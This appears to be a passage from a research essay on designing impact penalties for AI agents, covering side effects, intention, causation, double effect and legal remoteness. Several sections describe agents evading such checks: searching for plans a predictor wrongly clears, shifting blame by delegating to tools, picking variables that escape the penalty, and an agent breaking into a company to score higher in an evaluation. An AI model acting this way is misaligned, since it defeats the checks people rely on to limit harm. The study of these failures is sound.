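Ashton argues that an algorithm has no side effects in any meaningful sense until someone knows its purpose and has mapped the relevant causes. He takes this from medicine, where a side effect is a reaction secondary to the one the treatment is for. For example, some antihistamines cause drowsiness, which is a side effect for someone treating hay fever but the intended effect for someone taking the same drug to sleep. Measuring the drowsiness more carefully would not distinguish the two cases, because they differ in the purpose of taking the drug.

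The house example supports Ashton's point, because no one can tell whether the family's moving in is an intended consequence or a side effect without knowing whether the principal wanted a building or a home. Ashton adds that researchers have left the term "side effect" vague, and that calling a harm a side effect makes whoever caused it seem less responsible.

Suppose the principal's purpose is for the family to live in the house, and the agent builds it from the neighbour's walls. Step 1 lists the family's occupancy. Whether step 2 adds the neighbour's loss of the walls depends on what "require" means. The agent's plan requires the loss, because the walls are its only building material, but the principal's purpose doesn't, since the agent could have bought timber or used brick.

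Exempting only the effects that the purpose requires under every plan comes close to Krakovna's definition of a side effect as an impact that the agent did not need. Under Ashton's version, which he calls the "omelette requirement", the agent is not penalised for breaking the eggs an omelette needs, but it is still penalised for effects on the neighbour's walls.

Legal intention, however, appears to depend on what the plan requires. The man who bribed the mayor could presumably have exposed corruption in some other way, yet the court held that he intended the bribery. On this reading, the loss of the walls is an intended means, even if no one wanted it, so it is not on the list of side effects. A penalty that exempts everything on the first two lists would therefore excuse the damage, so the designer should again exempt only the ends (here, the outcomes from step 1).

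The parent's new job is still a side effect however the designer reads "require", because the family can live in the house without it.

If the agent locks the door, the family's occupancy is still an intended outcome, but it doesn't happen. Ashton doesn't class a failed intended outcome as a side effect, and tentatively suggests calling it an adverse outcome. The lockout therefore adds nothing to a penalty on side effects, which is why the locked house and the lived-in house tied at 9 when the family's occupancy was exempted.

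As under Krakovna's definition, reaching the store requires the agent to open the front door but not to leave it open. The procedure makes this distinction only if the model has separate variables for the door at different times, because a single variable for whether the agent ever opened the door can't represent closing it again. With separate variables, the open door is an intermediate outcome for a few seconds and a side effect after that.

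## Sixth view: no line can be drawn without human values

Ashton's procedure puts the parent's new job on the same list as the diesel in the neighbour's garden. But the principal would want the agent to stop the leak and leave the job alone. The obvious reason is that people welcome a new job but not a diesel leak. On the sixth view, every attempt to draw the line without human values will run into cases like this, because a penalty can't exempt the right changes without some information about what people value.

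### The bucket by the pool

The best-known argument for this view comes from *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019), a short post about a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the near edge, and its balance of salts differs slightly from the pool's. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool. If people care only about the amount of water in the bucket, the robot can undo this by refilling it from the pool. Restoring the original balance of salts would take a lot of difficult work, and nobody could recover the exact molecules.

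Armstrong imagines that the water might be ordinary water, water that someone has carefully salt-balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died. Suppose that the three buckets are physically identical, that kicking one saves time worth 0.5 points, and that the robot refills it from the pool afterwards. The penalty is 1 point for each counted feature that refilling fails to restore.

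| What the penalty counts | Ordinary water | Industrial water | Husband's bath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount and salts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Amount, salts and molecules | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whatever the owner cares about | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only the last penalty makes the robot kick the ordinary bucket and go round the other two. The others treat all three buckets alike.

Armstrong argues against making the robot go round every bucket for safety, because almost any action does large and irreversible harm by the standards of some possible goal, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Sometimes the robot should kick a bucket rather than go round it. In a comment on the post, Krakovna gave the example of a fire at the other end of the pool and suggested that the designer could then set a low λ. That would work, but the designer would be using her knowledge that the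 fire matters more than the water.

In the bucket example, how much the spill should count depends on the owner, but that is a question about the distance function d. The spill would be a side effect under Krakovna's definition even if the water were worthless, so the example doesn't quite show that the line between intended effects and side effects depends on values. The parent's job is better evidence that it does, because the agent would gain by preventing the job unless the penalty exempts it or gives it no weight.

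Krakovna told AXRP that she was not sure how much she liked the bucket example, but she pretty much agreed with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah that no useful impact measure can be value-agnostic. The word "useful" matters because a penalty that forbids everything needs no information about values and prevents every catastrophe the agent could cause. A useful penalty must prevent catastrophes while leaving the agent free to do what people want, and people's values determine which large changes are catastrophes. If people had valued human superiority at the board game Go above everything else, the program that first beat the best players would have been a disaster.

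Filan had asked her what distinguishes a butterfly that disturbs the weather from an agent that steers a hurricane into a city, other than that people care about one of them. This example supports the view less strongly than the bucket example does, because comparing forecasts separates the two cases without any information about human values.

### How far a value-free measure can go

Two other commenters on Armstrong's post tried to solve the bucket problem without consulting anyone's preferences. Michael Cohen proposed using the cost of replacement. Losing an expensive salt mixture would set back far more possible goals than losing a cheap one, so a penalty that averages over many goals should protect the expensive mixture more. Donald Hobson proposed looking at later consequences. If one bucket will be tipped into a pool and an identical one into a nuclear reactor that will explode if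 the salts are wrong, the robot's interference matters far more in the second case. The energy released is a rough measure of how much.

Both ideas deal fairly well with the industrial water, but neither protects the husband's bath water, which is easy to imitate and has no dramatic physical consequences. Armstrong similarly objected to Hobson that people's idea of "acceptably similar" varies with their purposes. Someone who just needs a liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol, while the widow would accept no substitute. An energy measure also ignores the direction of a change, so preventing a reactor from exploding counts as much as making it explode.

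Turner thought Armstrong expected the wrong thing from impact measures. Turner's penalty, which counts changes in what the agent could achieve, was never meant to determine from the state of the world what counts as a small impact on people, which he agreed would be very hard. He argued that what matters is that the agent doesn't take power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want, and on that view a lost bucket is a tolerable mistake.

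Krakovna restated the disagreement as one about how a penalty describes the world. A description that matches what people care about would distinguish the valuable bucket from the worthless one, but there is no way to ensure that a value-agnostic measure uses such a description. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner also found it cogent, but said the deeper disagreement was about what the measure needed to do.

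Turner's reply seems right for power-seeking, since an agent may be able to recognise a seizure of power without knowing people's goals. But the line between gaining power and not gaining it is different from the line between intended effects and side effects. A designer could accept his reply and still need human values to deal with the neighbour's garden.

### Some but not all of human preferences

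A complete account of what people value would make a separate penalty unnecessary. *Worrying about the Vase*, an earlier post, discussed penalising every change outside a list of permitted ones. A commenter on the post argued that some tasks, such as making money or winning a war, require an agent to learn people's values in detail anyway. Both tasks unavoidably have many side effects. To win a war acceptably, an agent would have to spare civilians and treat prisoners humanely, without valuing civilian lives so highly that human shields became an unbeatable tactic. An agent that understood this could apply its understanding to easier tasks.

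Armstrong's position lies between this view and a value-free measure. The bucket example shows that a penalty needs some information about human preferences. Like Naiff and Goel, though, Armstrong thinks it doesn't need all of them, because people with very different values can agree about impact. The widow's neighbours can see that the robot should leave the water alone even if they don't share her grief. Krakovna likewise thought a penalty would be worth having if it required less information about preferences than learning human values in general. She suggested putting that information into the weights on the options the agent must preserve, and thought the agent might infer some of it from the state it finds the world in. If people have kept a vase intact on a busy table, they probably care about it.

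Nobody has measured how much less information this would take. People also seem to agree more easily about disasters than about the side effects of ordinary tasks. Two neighbours may agree that an agent shouldn't flood the street but disagree about whether a new house that blocks one neighbour's view is a harm.

The reply to the commenter on *Worrying about the Vase* was that designers may not know whether an agent has learned their values correctly, so a penalty is a second line of defence, like an off switch. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the related reason that a reward with a separate part for low impact might be easier for people to interpret and check.

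An impact penalty helps most when it fails on different occasions from the learned reward. If each misses 5% of harms and their errors are independent, both will miss the same harm 0.25% of the time. If the penalty gets its information about values from the same model as the reward, that figure could be close to 5%.

### Predicting what people would object to

A designer who accepts the sixth view can have the agent predict what people would object to, ask them, or do both. According to a comment on *Worrying about the Vase*, researchers in Satinder Singh's laboratory combined a list of features that an agent may change with a procedure for asking a person about a few others.

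The fullest debate about prediction took place in the comments under *Low impact*, a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the house example, wrote for the website Arbital. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky and proposed an agent that avoids changing a variable if it predicts that a person, when asked, would call the change problematic, so nobody would have to list the forbidden changes. An agent that predicted badly would be unsure about many variables, and it would leave them alone if it handled that uncertainty sensibly.

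Christiano also argued that this agent should do at least as well as one with a hand-written impact measure. Suppose the agent can learn the simple concept of a big change but not the more complicated concept of an important one. If 1% of big changes are important, it can treat every big change as having a 1% chance of being important, which amounts to penalizing big changes. Anything else it learns about people's judgements should improve on that. He added that machine learning had a better record than working out such concepts by hand, and that he doubted low impact would ever have a clean theoretical definition.

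In the house example, let the penalty for each change be its size multiplied by the chance that a person would object. Suppose the agent estimates that chance at 0.01 for the family moving in, 0.02 for buying timber and 0.98 for stripping the neighbour's house. The plan the principal wanted scores 10 − 0.04 − 0.02 = 9.94. If the agent strips the neighbour's house instead of buying timber, it scores 10 − 0.04 − 4.90 = 5.06. This weighted penalty is a large improvement on the original one and requires no theory of intention or causation.

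Locking the door still scores slightly higher, at 9.98. If the family stays homeless, nothing changes from the baseline, so there is nothing to object to, while the family moving in is penalized 0.04 points because the agent slightly doubts that people want it. The designer could fix this by having the agent predict objections to whole plans instead of changes, since almost anyone would object to a plan that included locking the family out. But the predictions would then depend on whether the agent had done the task properly as well as whether it had done damage, which would make the predictor close to a second reward function.

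Yudkowsky worried that a trained classifier might learn the wrong category of "problematic", one that matched people's answers on every case it had seen but failed when the agent became able to do new things. He compared this to a neural network that misclassifies a pattern of static, and noted that an agent's planner would in effect search for such patterns. He hoped that low impact might have a simple core that people could understand explicitly, so that they would know what the agent had learned. Christiano accepted that the change to worry about was the move from weak agents with dumb plans to smart agents with clever ones, including plans designed to look low-impact.

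Search makes a predictor's rare errors much more important. A predictor that wrongly clears one harmful plan in 10,000 will rarely be wrong about a harmful plan picked at random. But an agent that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that the predictor wrongly clears, and may prefer one of them because that plan earns more reward.

Language models have since strengthened Christiano's side of the argument in everyday cases. A model asked in plain words whether a builder should strip the neighbour's walls can give a sensible answer. Yudkowsky's worry about unfamiliar plans found by heavy search remains, but his alternative depends on finding the simple core, and no definition proposed so far provides it.

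### Ranking effects for a person to check

An impact measure can also be useful without entering the agent's score. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes the hope that "big impact" is a simpler category than "bad impact", so that an agent could avoid the bad impacts by checking all its big ones with the user. In the house example, the agent would report the neighbour's loss (5), the family's new home (4) and the timber (1). The principal would approve the home and the timber and forbid the neighbour's loss. The measure would not have to be value-free in its results, because she would supply the values herself. The agent would not lose points for the family's new home, so it would have no reason to prevent it.

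This depends on how much people can check. In the exchange under *Low impact*, Yudkowsky imagined a team of 10 checkers who could each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day. If a catastrophic act came 1,000th on the agent's list, the team would not reach it, because their 400 quick checks would take them less than halfway there.

If 1% of big effects are important, as Christiano's figure has it, a plan with 10,000 big effects has 100 important ones. A team that quickly checked 400 at random would expect to find 4 of them. Ranking by physical size should do better than chance where the worst effects are also the largest, as with a plan that would poison a river. It would do badly with the husband's bath water, which would come near the bottom of the list. Ranking by predicted objections would help, and an error in the predictor would do less damage than it would in a penalty, provided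 that the people checking still reached the effect it had misjudged.

### What people mean by "intentionally"

Experiments on ordinary judgement suggest that a designer would go badly wrong by also asking people which effects of a plan are intentional and using their answers to learn the distinction between intended effects and side effects.

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Half the participants read this version, and 82% of them said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The other half read a version in which the programme helps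 the environment, and the chairman is equally aware of the effect and equally indifferent to it. Only 23% of them said he helped the environment intentionally.

Researchers disagree about why. Knobe concluded that people's moral judgements help determine what they count as intentional. Psychologists who follow Mark Alicke think that people want to blame the chairman and exaggerate his control over the harm to justify blaming him. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) attributes the result to a general habit of inferring intention from suffering, which leads people to infer more intention from a bad outcome than from a good one. Richard Holton argues that someone who knowingly breaks a norm does so intentionally, but someone who complies with a norm does so intentionally only if the norm guided him.

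Edouard Machery's explanation doesn't mention morality. He proposes that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and that they think of costs as incurred intentionally. In his example, a man buys a drink after learning that the price has gone up by a dollar, and people tend to say he paid the extra dollar intentionally. In another version, the drink comes with a free cup, and people are less likely to say he got the cup intentionally. But the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment, so the harm is a cost mainly by other people's standards.

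On any of these explanations, a program that reproduced ordinary use of "intentionally" would need information about what is bad, forbidden or a drawback. But other usable notions of intention may not need it, since a designer can define a technical term as she likes. By the test Ward and colleagues propose, neither chairman intended the effect on the environment, because each would still start the programme for the profit if the effect were going to happen anyway. In addition, Knobe's participants were judging whether a chairman affected the environment intentionally, which Bratman had already distinguished from intending to affect it.

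Using people's answers as labels is dangerous. A penalty that exempts whatever people call intentional would exempt the chairman's harm and penalize his help, which is the reverse of what the designer wants.

Language models can learn the same asymmetry. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested models on 80 stories like Knobe's, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one story, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The models rated how intentional each side effect was on a scale from 0 to 10, 283 times per story. Each model came in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The figures for people come from an earlier study in which 22 participants rated 20 of the stories.

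| Who rated the stories | Harmful effects | Helpful effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama 8B, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 27B, base | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 |
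| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

Fine-tuning widened the gap in every model. Suppose a designer used such ratings to decide how much of each effect to exempt from the penalty, from none at a rating of 0 to all at a rating of 10. With the human ratings, an agent would lose 1.2 points for a harmful effect of size 5 and 2.8 points for a helpful one. With the ratings from the largest fine-tuned model, it would lose less than 0.1 points for the harmful effect and 3.1 for the helpful one.

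Raimondi and colleagues almost eliminated the asymmetry in the three mid-sized models by replacing each fine-tuned model's internal activity at one layer with its base model's. The gap fell to zero in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. Average scores on four general tests fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, though Mistral lost about 10 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A designer might therefore be able to get more even-handed ratings from a model, but equal ratings for harm and help still wouldn't measure what the chairman was aiming at. The base models rated harm and help nearly equally, but they mostly gave middling scores to everything.

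### Who people think caused the harm

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge causation, rather than intention, when an AI system is involved. They ran five online experiments, with 50 participants in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system chooses to hack bank accounts. Participants rated how far the AI and the user had each caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 80 for the AI and 42 for the user.

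When the user ordered the hacking, the ranking reversed, and participants gave the user 82 and the AI 62, although the AI still carried out the theft. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts, participants gave the person about 83 and the AI about 56. They held the human more responsible whether he gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado think this is probably because people see an AI system under orders as having little autonomy.

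Other people's conduct affected the ratings too. When the story added a developer who had skipped security testing, participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI, and their ratings of the user fell. The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating dropped from 51 to 25, although his instruction was the same. The language model was rated 69, compared with 80 for the undivided system. If a penalty followed these ratings, an agent could reduce its share about 14% by handing the last step to a separate tool.

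In the first experiment, 26% of participants' explanations for their ratings mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned the breaking of a norm. Ordinary judgements of causation therefore seem to include much of what the legal realists suspected in proximate cause. Carro and Lagnado offer their results as a description of common sense, on which courts often rely, not as a theory of what causation is. A designer can still compute but-for or NESS causation from a causal model without asking anyone for a judgement. All the stories ended in financial loss, so the experiments don't show whether people would divide credit for a benefit in the same way. An impact penalty has to deal with benefits as well.

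## Whose intention counts, and under which description

Courts and defenders of double effect treat a harm more severely when someone intended it. An impact penalty that exempted whatever the agent intended would do the opposite. It would excuse the loss of the neighbour's walls, which the agent intended, but penalise the diesel in his garden, which was a side effect, even though most people would blame a builder more for the walls.

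Much of this conflict disappears once the designer asks whose intention is in question. A court is judging the person who acted, so it looks at what that person was trying to do. The penalty is there to let the principal have what she asked for without other damage, so the exemption should follow her aims. The agent's aims can differ from hers in both directions:

| | The agent's plan aims at it | The agent's plan does not aim at it |
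|---|---|---|
| The principal wants it | The house stands: exempt | The family moves in, when the reward counts only the finished house: exempt |
| The principal does not want it | The neighbour's walls come down to supply timber: penalise | Diesel leaks over the neighbour's garden: penalise |

Whether the agent should lose points depends only on what the principal wants. A designer could still follow the courts and penalise unwanted effects more heavily when the agent intends them. Suppose the penalty exempts the principal's ends and counts the agent's means twice. Buying timber then scores 8 and stripping the neighbour's house scores 0, compared with 9 and 5 at equal weights. The extra weight has some justification, because if the neighbour puts up a fence, an agent that needs the walls will look for a way round it. But equal weights don't require a reliable test of what the plan aims at,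 and they don't reward the agent for making deliberate damage look accidental.

The loss of the walls is a side effect of the principal's task, but the term can mislead because the agent's plan depended on that loss. Ashton warned that calling a harm a side effect makes whoever caused it seem less responsible. He counts necessary means as intended partly so that nobody can plead innocence by claiming to have intended only the final result. He thinks this matters particularly in machine learning, where people supply the objective and give little guidance on how to reach it.

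Criminal law already separates the principal from the algorithm to some extent. According to Ashton's work on definitions of intent, a principal who uses an algorithm to commit a crime is as guilty as someone who uses any other tool. Her liability is less clear if the algorithm found the criminal method by itself. Someone who encourages another person to commit a crime can be liable as an accessory, but only if that other person commits one, and in law a program can't commit a crime. A court might still find the principal negligent, and in some circumstances it can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

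Some of the conflict remains when the principal herself wants the harm. If she wants the neighbour's house gone, a court would treat that purpose as a reason to blame her, but the penalty would exempt the result. An exemption based on her aims protects other people from harm caused by the agent's methods, but not from harm she intends.

### Several principals

More than one person usually shapes what an agent does. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) divides this influence into five layers: choosing the system's objective, training it, deploying it for a particular use, giving it instructions, and watching for harm afterwards. Hilbert proposes that courts trace a harm back through these layers and grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how far it could foresee that category of harm.

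He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker of a one-faced die knows how every throw will land, while the maker of a fair six-sided die has chosen the odds but not the result of any throw. If a rare run of throws could cause damage, a clear warning might shift responsibility to the user, but randomness would not excuse a maker who gave no warning.

The designer of an impact penalty has to decide whose aims earn an exemption. Suppose a developer trains a building agent, a contractor deploys it, and the principal orders a house for their family. The contractor also wants photographs of the family at home for its advertising. If any one party's aim earns an exemption, the agent can photograph the family without penalty. If all three parties have to share the aim, the agent gets no exemption for housing the family, because the developer has never heard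 of them. The best rule is probably to exempt only the aims of the person who set the task, here the principal, and let the contractor and the developer add restrictions.

Hilbert's method can't be used to choose between these rules. He argues that every output of a current AI system can be traced back to human choices. One of his examples is a cybersecurity agent that broke into another company to score higher in an evaluation, after its operators had switched off its safety classifiers. He thinks that when a system does something unexpected while pursuing a goal that a person gave it, that person's responsibility increases. But if every output goes back to somebody's intention, the family's new home and the diesel both do, so tracing them back doesn't separate them. Hilbert's test for liability also depends on whether a category of harm was foreseeable, so it is closer to the fourth view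 than to the fifth.

### Effects the principal never considered

The principal may never have thought about the parent's job or about diesel. She can't have intended effects she never considered, so the designer needs a default for them. If the penalty counts them all, the agent gains by preventing the job, but if it exempts them all, the agent can spill diesel without penalty.

The agent could ask her, if it knew when to ask. Taylor and colleagues treat knowing when to ask as a separate research problem, which they call inductive ambiguity identification. They retell a story about a neural network that the US army built to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy day, so the network learned to judge brightness. A better learner would have noticed that it had never seen a Soviet tank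 under cloud, kept open whether the labels depended on the tank or the brightness, and asked about a picture that would distinguish the two.

Suppose the principal has already approved a path, a fence and a boiler for the new house. The agent has two possible explanations for her approval: she wants changes that help the family, or she wants changes on the plot. Neither covers the diesel leak in the neighbour's garden, so the agent penalises it without asking her. Only the first covers the parent's job, which helps the family but is not on the plot, so the agent asks her about it.

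This would save the principal many questions, but it works only if the agent's candidate explanations include a good one. Taylor and colleagues say the hard part is having the right variables. They also note that neural networks are often overconfident and don't identify such ambiguities by default.

Her answer also isn't evidence of what she intended. If she says she is glad about the job, she is telling the agent what she values, which is the information a penalty needs according to the sixth view. The agent's wording could also influence her answer. "A parent will find work" and "a parent will be away from the children all day" may describe the same change, and she might approve of it under one description and object under the other.

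### What the bomber was aiming at

The same event can be intended under one description and unintended under another, which has caused serious trouble for defenders of double effect. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a terror bomber who says he doesn't intend to kill anyone. He needs the civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders, and his plan would work just as well if they came back to life after the war. If the bomber may describe his means this narrowly, double effect becomes "limitlessly permissive", as McMahan (1994) puts it in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

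Foot had raised the problem with a story about potholers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they blast him out and then say they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought his death was much too close to the explosion for the potholers to claim they intended only the explosion. But she acknowledged that defenders of double effect would find it hard to say how close is too close.

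FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, first replies that the bomber has mistaken a means for a side effect. The bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them, so he intends their deaths as a means of making them seem dead. But he could then say that he intended only to hit them hard enough to make them look dead. His position would then be the same as that of the explorers, who don't remove the man by killing him either.

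For these cases FitzPatrick distinguishes causing from constituting. Turning a runaway tram onto a side track causes the death of a man further along it, so the driver can intend the turn without intending the death. But blowing a man to bits constitutes killing him, so anyone who knows this and intends to blow him to bits also intends to kill him. FitzPatrick makes an exception for connections that exist only by convention. If a university withdraws financial aid from any student with an F, a teacher can intend to give the F without intending the loss of aid, because other people made that rule.

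One objection is that the test may depend too heavily on timing. FitzPatrick considers a woman who cuts an attacker to distract him while she escapes, knowing that he will later bleed to death. He contrasts this with the cave case because the death comes after the cut. But if the explorers used a smaller charge, which threw the man clear with injuries that would kill him the next day, the same reasoning would imply that they intended a terrible injury but not his death. It is hard to believe that the size of the charge makes so much difference to what they intend.

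It is also hard to decide what counts as part of a target. FitzPatrick thinks that someone who destroys a whole area to kill one militant also intends the deaths of the civilians in it, since destroying an area partly means destroying what it contains. He compares this to erasing a computer file, which erases the text in it. But a pilot who aims at a munitions plant, knowing that the fallout will kill the people next door, doesn't intend their deaths, even though he could be dropping the same bomb on the same spot as someone who aims to destroy the whole area.

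Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the question of closeness. His version of double effect applies when an agent deliberately involves someone in something to further the agent's purpose and that person comes to harm as a result, even if the agent doesn't intend the harm. Quinn calls this direct agency and thinks it is harder to justify, because the agent treats the victim as available for his purposes. The bomber and the explorers both act in this way, even if they say they don't intend the deaths.

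Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, answer with a story about Jack, who wants to ask Mary out in the library but feels awkward because Sam is there. Jack falsely tells Sam that there is music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him. Jack has deliberately involved Sam in something to further his own purpose, and Sam has died as a result, but nobody would compare Jack to a terror bomber. Quinn could reply that the harm must come from exactly what served the agent's purpose. Sam's absence from the library served Jack's purpose, but Sam died because of the drive. The bomber can then say that the civilians' seeming dead served his purpose and that something else harmed them. Quinn would again need to say how closely the harm must be connected to what served the agent's purpose.

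Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, keep Quinn's distinction but apply it only where the agent foresees the harm, which excludes Jack. They also argue that people have a right against this kind of treatment that doesn't depend on their other rights. Their version seems to handle the bomber and the potholers better than the others do. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Quinn's distinction counts a wide range of acts as suspect, including some killings in self-defence that many people think are permissible. Something other than double effect would then have to explain why those killings are permissible.

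Another limitation for an impact penalty is that direct agency concerns the use of people. An agent that strips the neighbour's house while he is on holiday uses his walls but arguably doesn't involve him in anything. The designer would have to decide whether using someone's property counts as using the person.

*Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* combines two versions of the closeness objection into a dilemma and argues that the problem remains unsolved.

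A penalty that exempts only the principal's ends avoids many of these disputes. The explorers' end is to get out of the cave, and the bomber's is to make the enemy surrender. Neither end includes anybody's death, so the penalty counts the deaths in both cases, and nobody has to decide how close a means is to a harm.

The difficulty returns if the principal describes her end too broadly. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a rich eccentric promises billions for famine relief if someone enters his zoo at night and kills the first mammal they see. The first mammal is the zookeeper. The killer argues that he intended only to kill a mammal, since it made no difference to him that this one was human. If an AI agent were given the same task and its penalty exempted the death of "the first mammal", the penalty would not count the zookeeper's death.

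### Burning or explosion

Judges face a similar choice when they ask whether a harm was of a foreseeable kind. In 1958 Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp to play with. The younger boy knocked it into the hole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded, severely burning him. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion.

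The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 law review article, reports that on appeal, counsel for the Post Office accepted that someone might have foreseen a minor burn but argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords disagreed and found for the boy. Lord Reid said the injuries differed only in degree from burns that anyone could have expected. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance". Under that distinction, a boy could have recovered damages if a lamp set his clothes alight, but not if it exploded in his face.

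Nine months later the Court of Appeal drew what looks like an equally fine distinction. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), someone at a factory knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees. Nobody thought this was dangerous, but a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. His lawyer argued that a splash was foreseeable and could also have caused burns, and that the eruption was really a larger splash. Lord Justice Harman replied that the damage was "of an entirely different kind", and the worker lost.

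Both claimants should win if the kind of harm is "burns", and both should lose if it is "injury from an explosion" in one case and "injury from an eruption" in the other. Lord Justice Diplock's reasoning explains the different results better. Leaving the manhole unguarded was careless because a child might get burned. The only known danger in letting the cover slip was a splash, and no splash had hurt the worker, so the employer had broken no duty to him. On this view, people are liable only for harm within the risks that made their conduct careless. But a court must still decide whether the risk at the bath was "splashing" or "hot liquid getting out". The Privy Council cast doubt on the decision in 2004, according to the case note *Doughty v Turner Ltd*.

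### One variable or two

Using a causal model doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose its variables. The test of Ward and colleagues asks whether an agent would still act if an outcome were guaranteed. In one model of the terror bomber's raid, the bombing causes the civilians' deaths, the deaths make the civilians appear dead, and that appearance causes the surrender. If the deaths were guaranteed, the bomber would get his surrender without flying, so he intends them under this test. A second model of the same raid adds a variable for the bombs hitting the civilians, which separately causes the deaths and the appearance of death. In this model the deaths don't lead to anything the bomber wants, so he doesn't intend them.

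The choice of variables can also change what an agent does. Suppose an old oak stands where the principal wants the house. The agent can fell it, or move it to a park and lose 3 points. The house earns 10 points, λ is 1, the oak's death is a change of size 5, and the penalty exempts the principal's ends. The example leaves out the timber.

The first model has a single variable for the state of the plot, with the values "oak" and "house". The principal wants it to change from "oak" to "house", so the whole change is exempt, including the oak's death. Felling scores 10 and moving scores 7, so the agent fells the oak.

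The second model has separate variables for whether the house stands and whether the oak is alive. The principal's goal covers only the house. The score for felling the oak is now 10 − 5 = 5 and the score for moving it is still 7, so the agent moves it.

A designer can take splitting too far, even though it seems to be the cautious choice. Suppose the third model also divides the ground under the house into 40 patches of grass and counts the death of each as a change of size 0.3. Building the house kills all 40 patches wherever the oak goes, so every plan that includes the house loses another 12 points.

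| Variables in the model | Fell the oak | Move the oak | Do nothing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot | 10 | 7 | 0 | Fells the oak |
| The house and the oak | 5 | 7 | 0 | Moves the oak |
| The house, the oak and 40 patches of grass | −7 | −5 | 0 | Builds nothing |

The designer could fix the total weight, so that adding variables doesn't make the penalty larger. If the oak and the 40 patches share a weight of 5 equally, each gets about 0.12. Felling the oak then scores 5 and moving it scores about 2.1, so the agent builds the house but fells the oak again, because most of the weight is now on the grass.

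FitzPatrick's distinction might suggest which variables to merge. The house and the oak should stay separate, because the house standing on the plot doesn't consist in the oak being dead. The oak could live in a park. The grass would also get its own variables, because its connection to the house is causal: the house kills it by cutting off its light.

An agent that could choose its own variables would do best with a single variable for the whole plot, because felling the oak would then score 10. If the designer chooses the variables, she has to decide that the oak should have one and the grass shouldn't. If she decides this because the neighbours are fond of the oak, the penalty depends on the neighbours' values, even though those values don't appear in the formula.

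## Whether learned agents have intentions that can be tested

A penalty that exempts only the principal's ends doesn't require anyone to find out what the agent was trying to do. A designer may still want to know, to predict what the agent will do next or to penalize deliberate damage more heavily.

The causal definitions of intention need a goal in the form of a utility function, a causal model that contains the agent's beliefs, and a set of alternative actions. In the examples so far, somebody wrote these down. A trained neural network consists of numerical weights that turn an input into an output, and none of the weights are labelled "goal" or "belief".

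Some agents don't predict outcomes. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Suppose a building agent has learned the value 9 for taking down the neighbour's wall and 8 for driving to the timber yard. Under the definitions, whether it took down the wall to get timber depends on what it would do if it already had timber. The two values don't show this, so someone has to put the agent in that situation and watch.

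An agent may also learn a goal that differs from the reward it received in training. If every house in training had a red door, an agent rewarded for building houses might learn to produce red doors instead, and nothing in its training record would show which goal it had learned.

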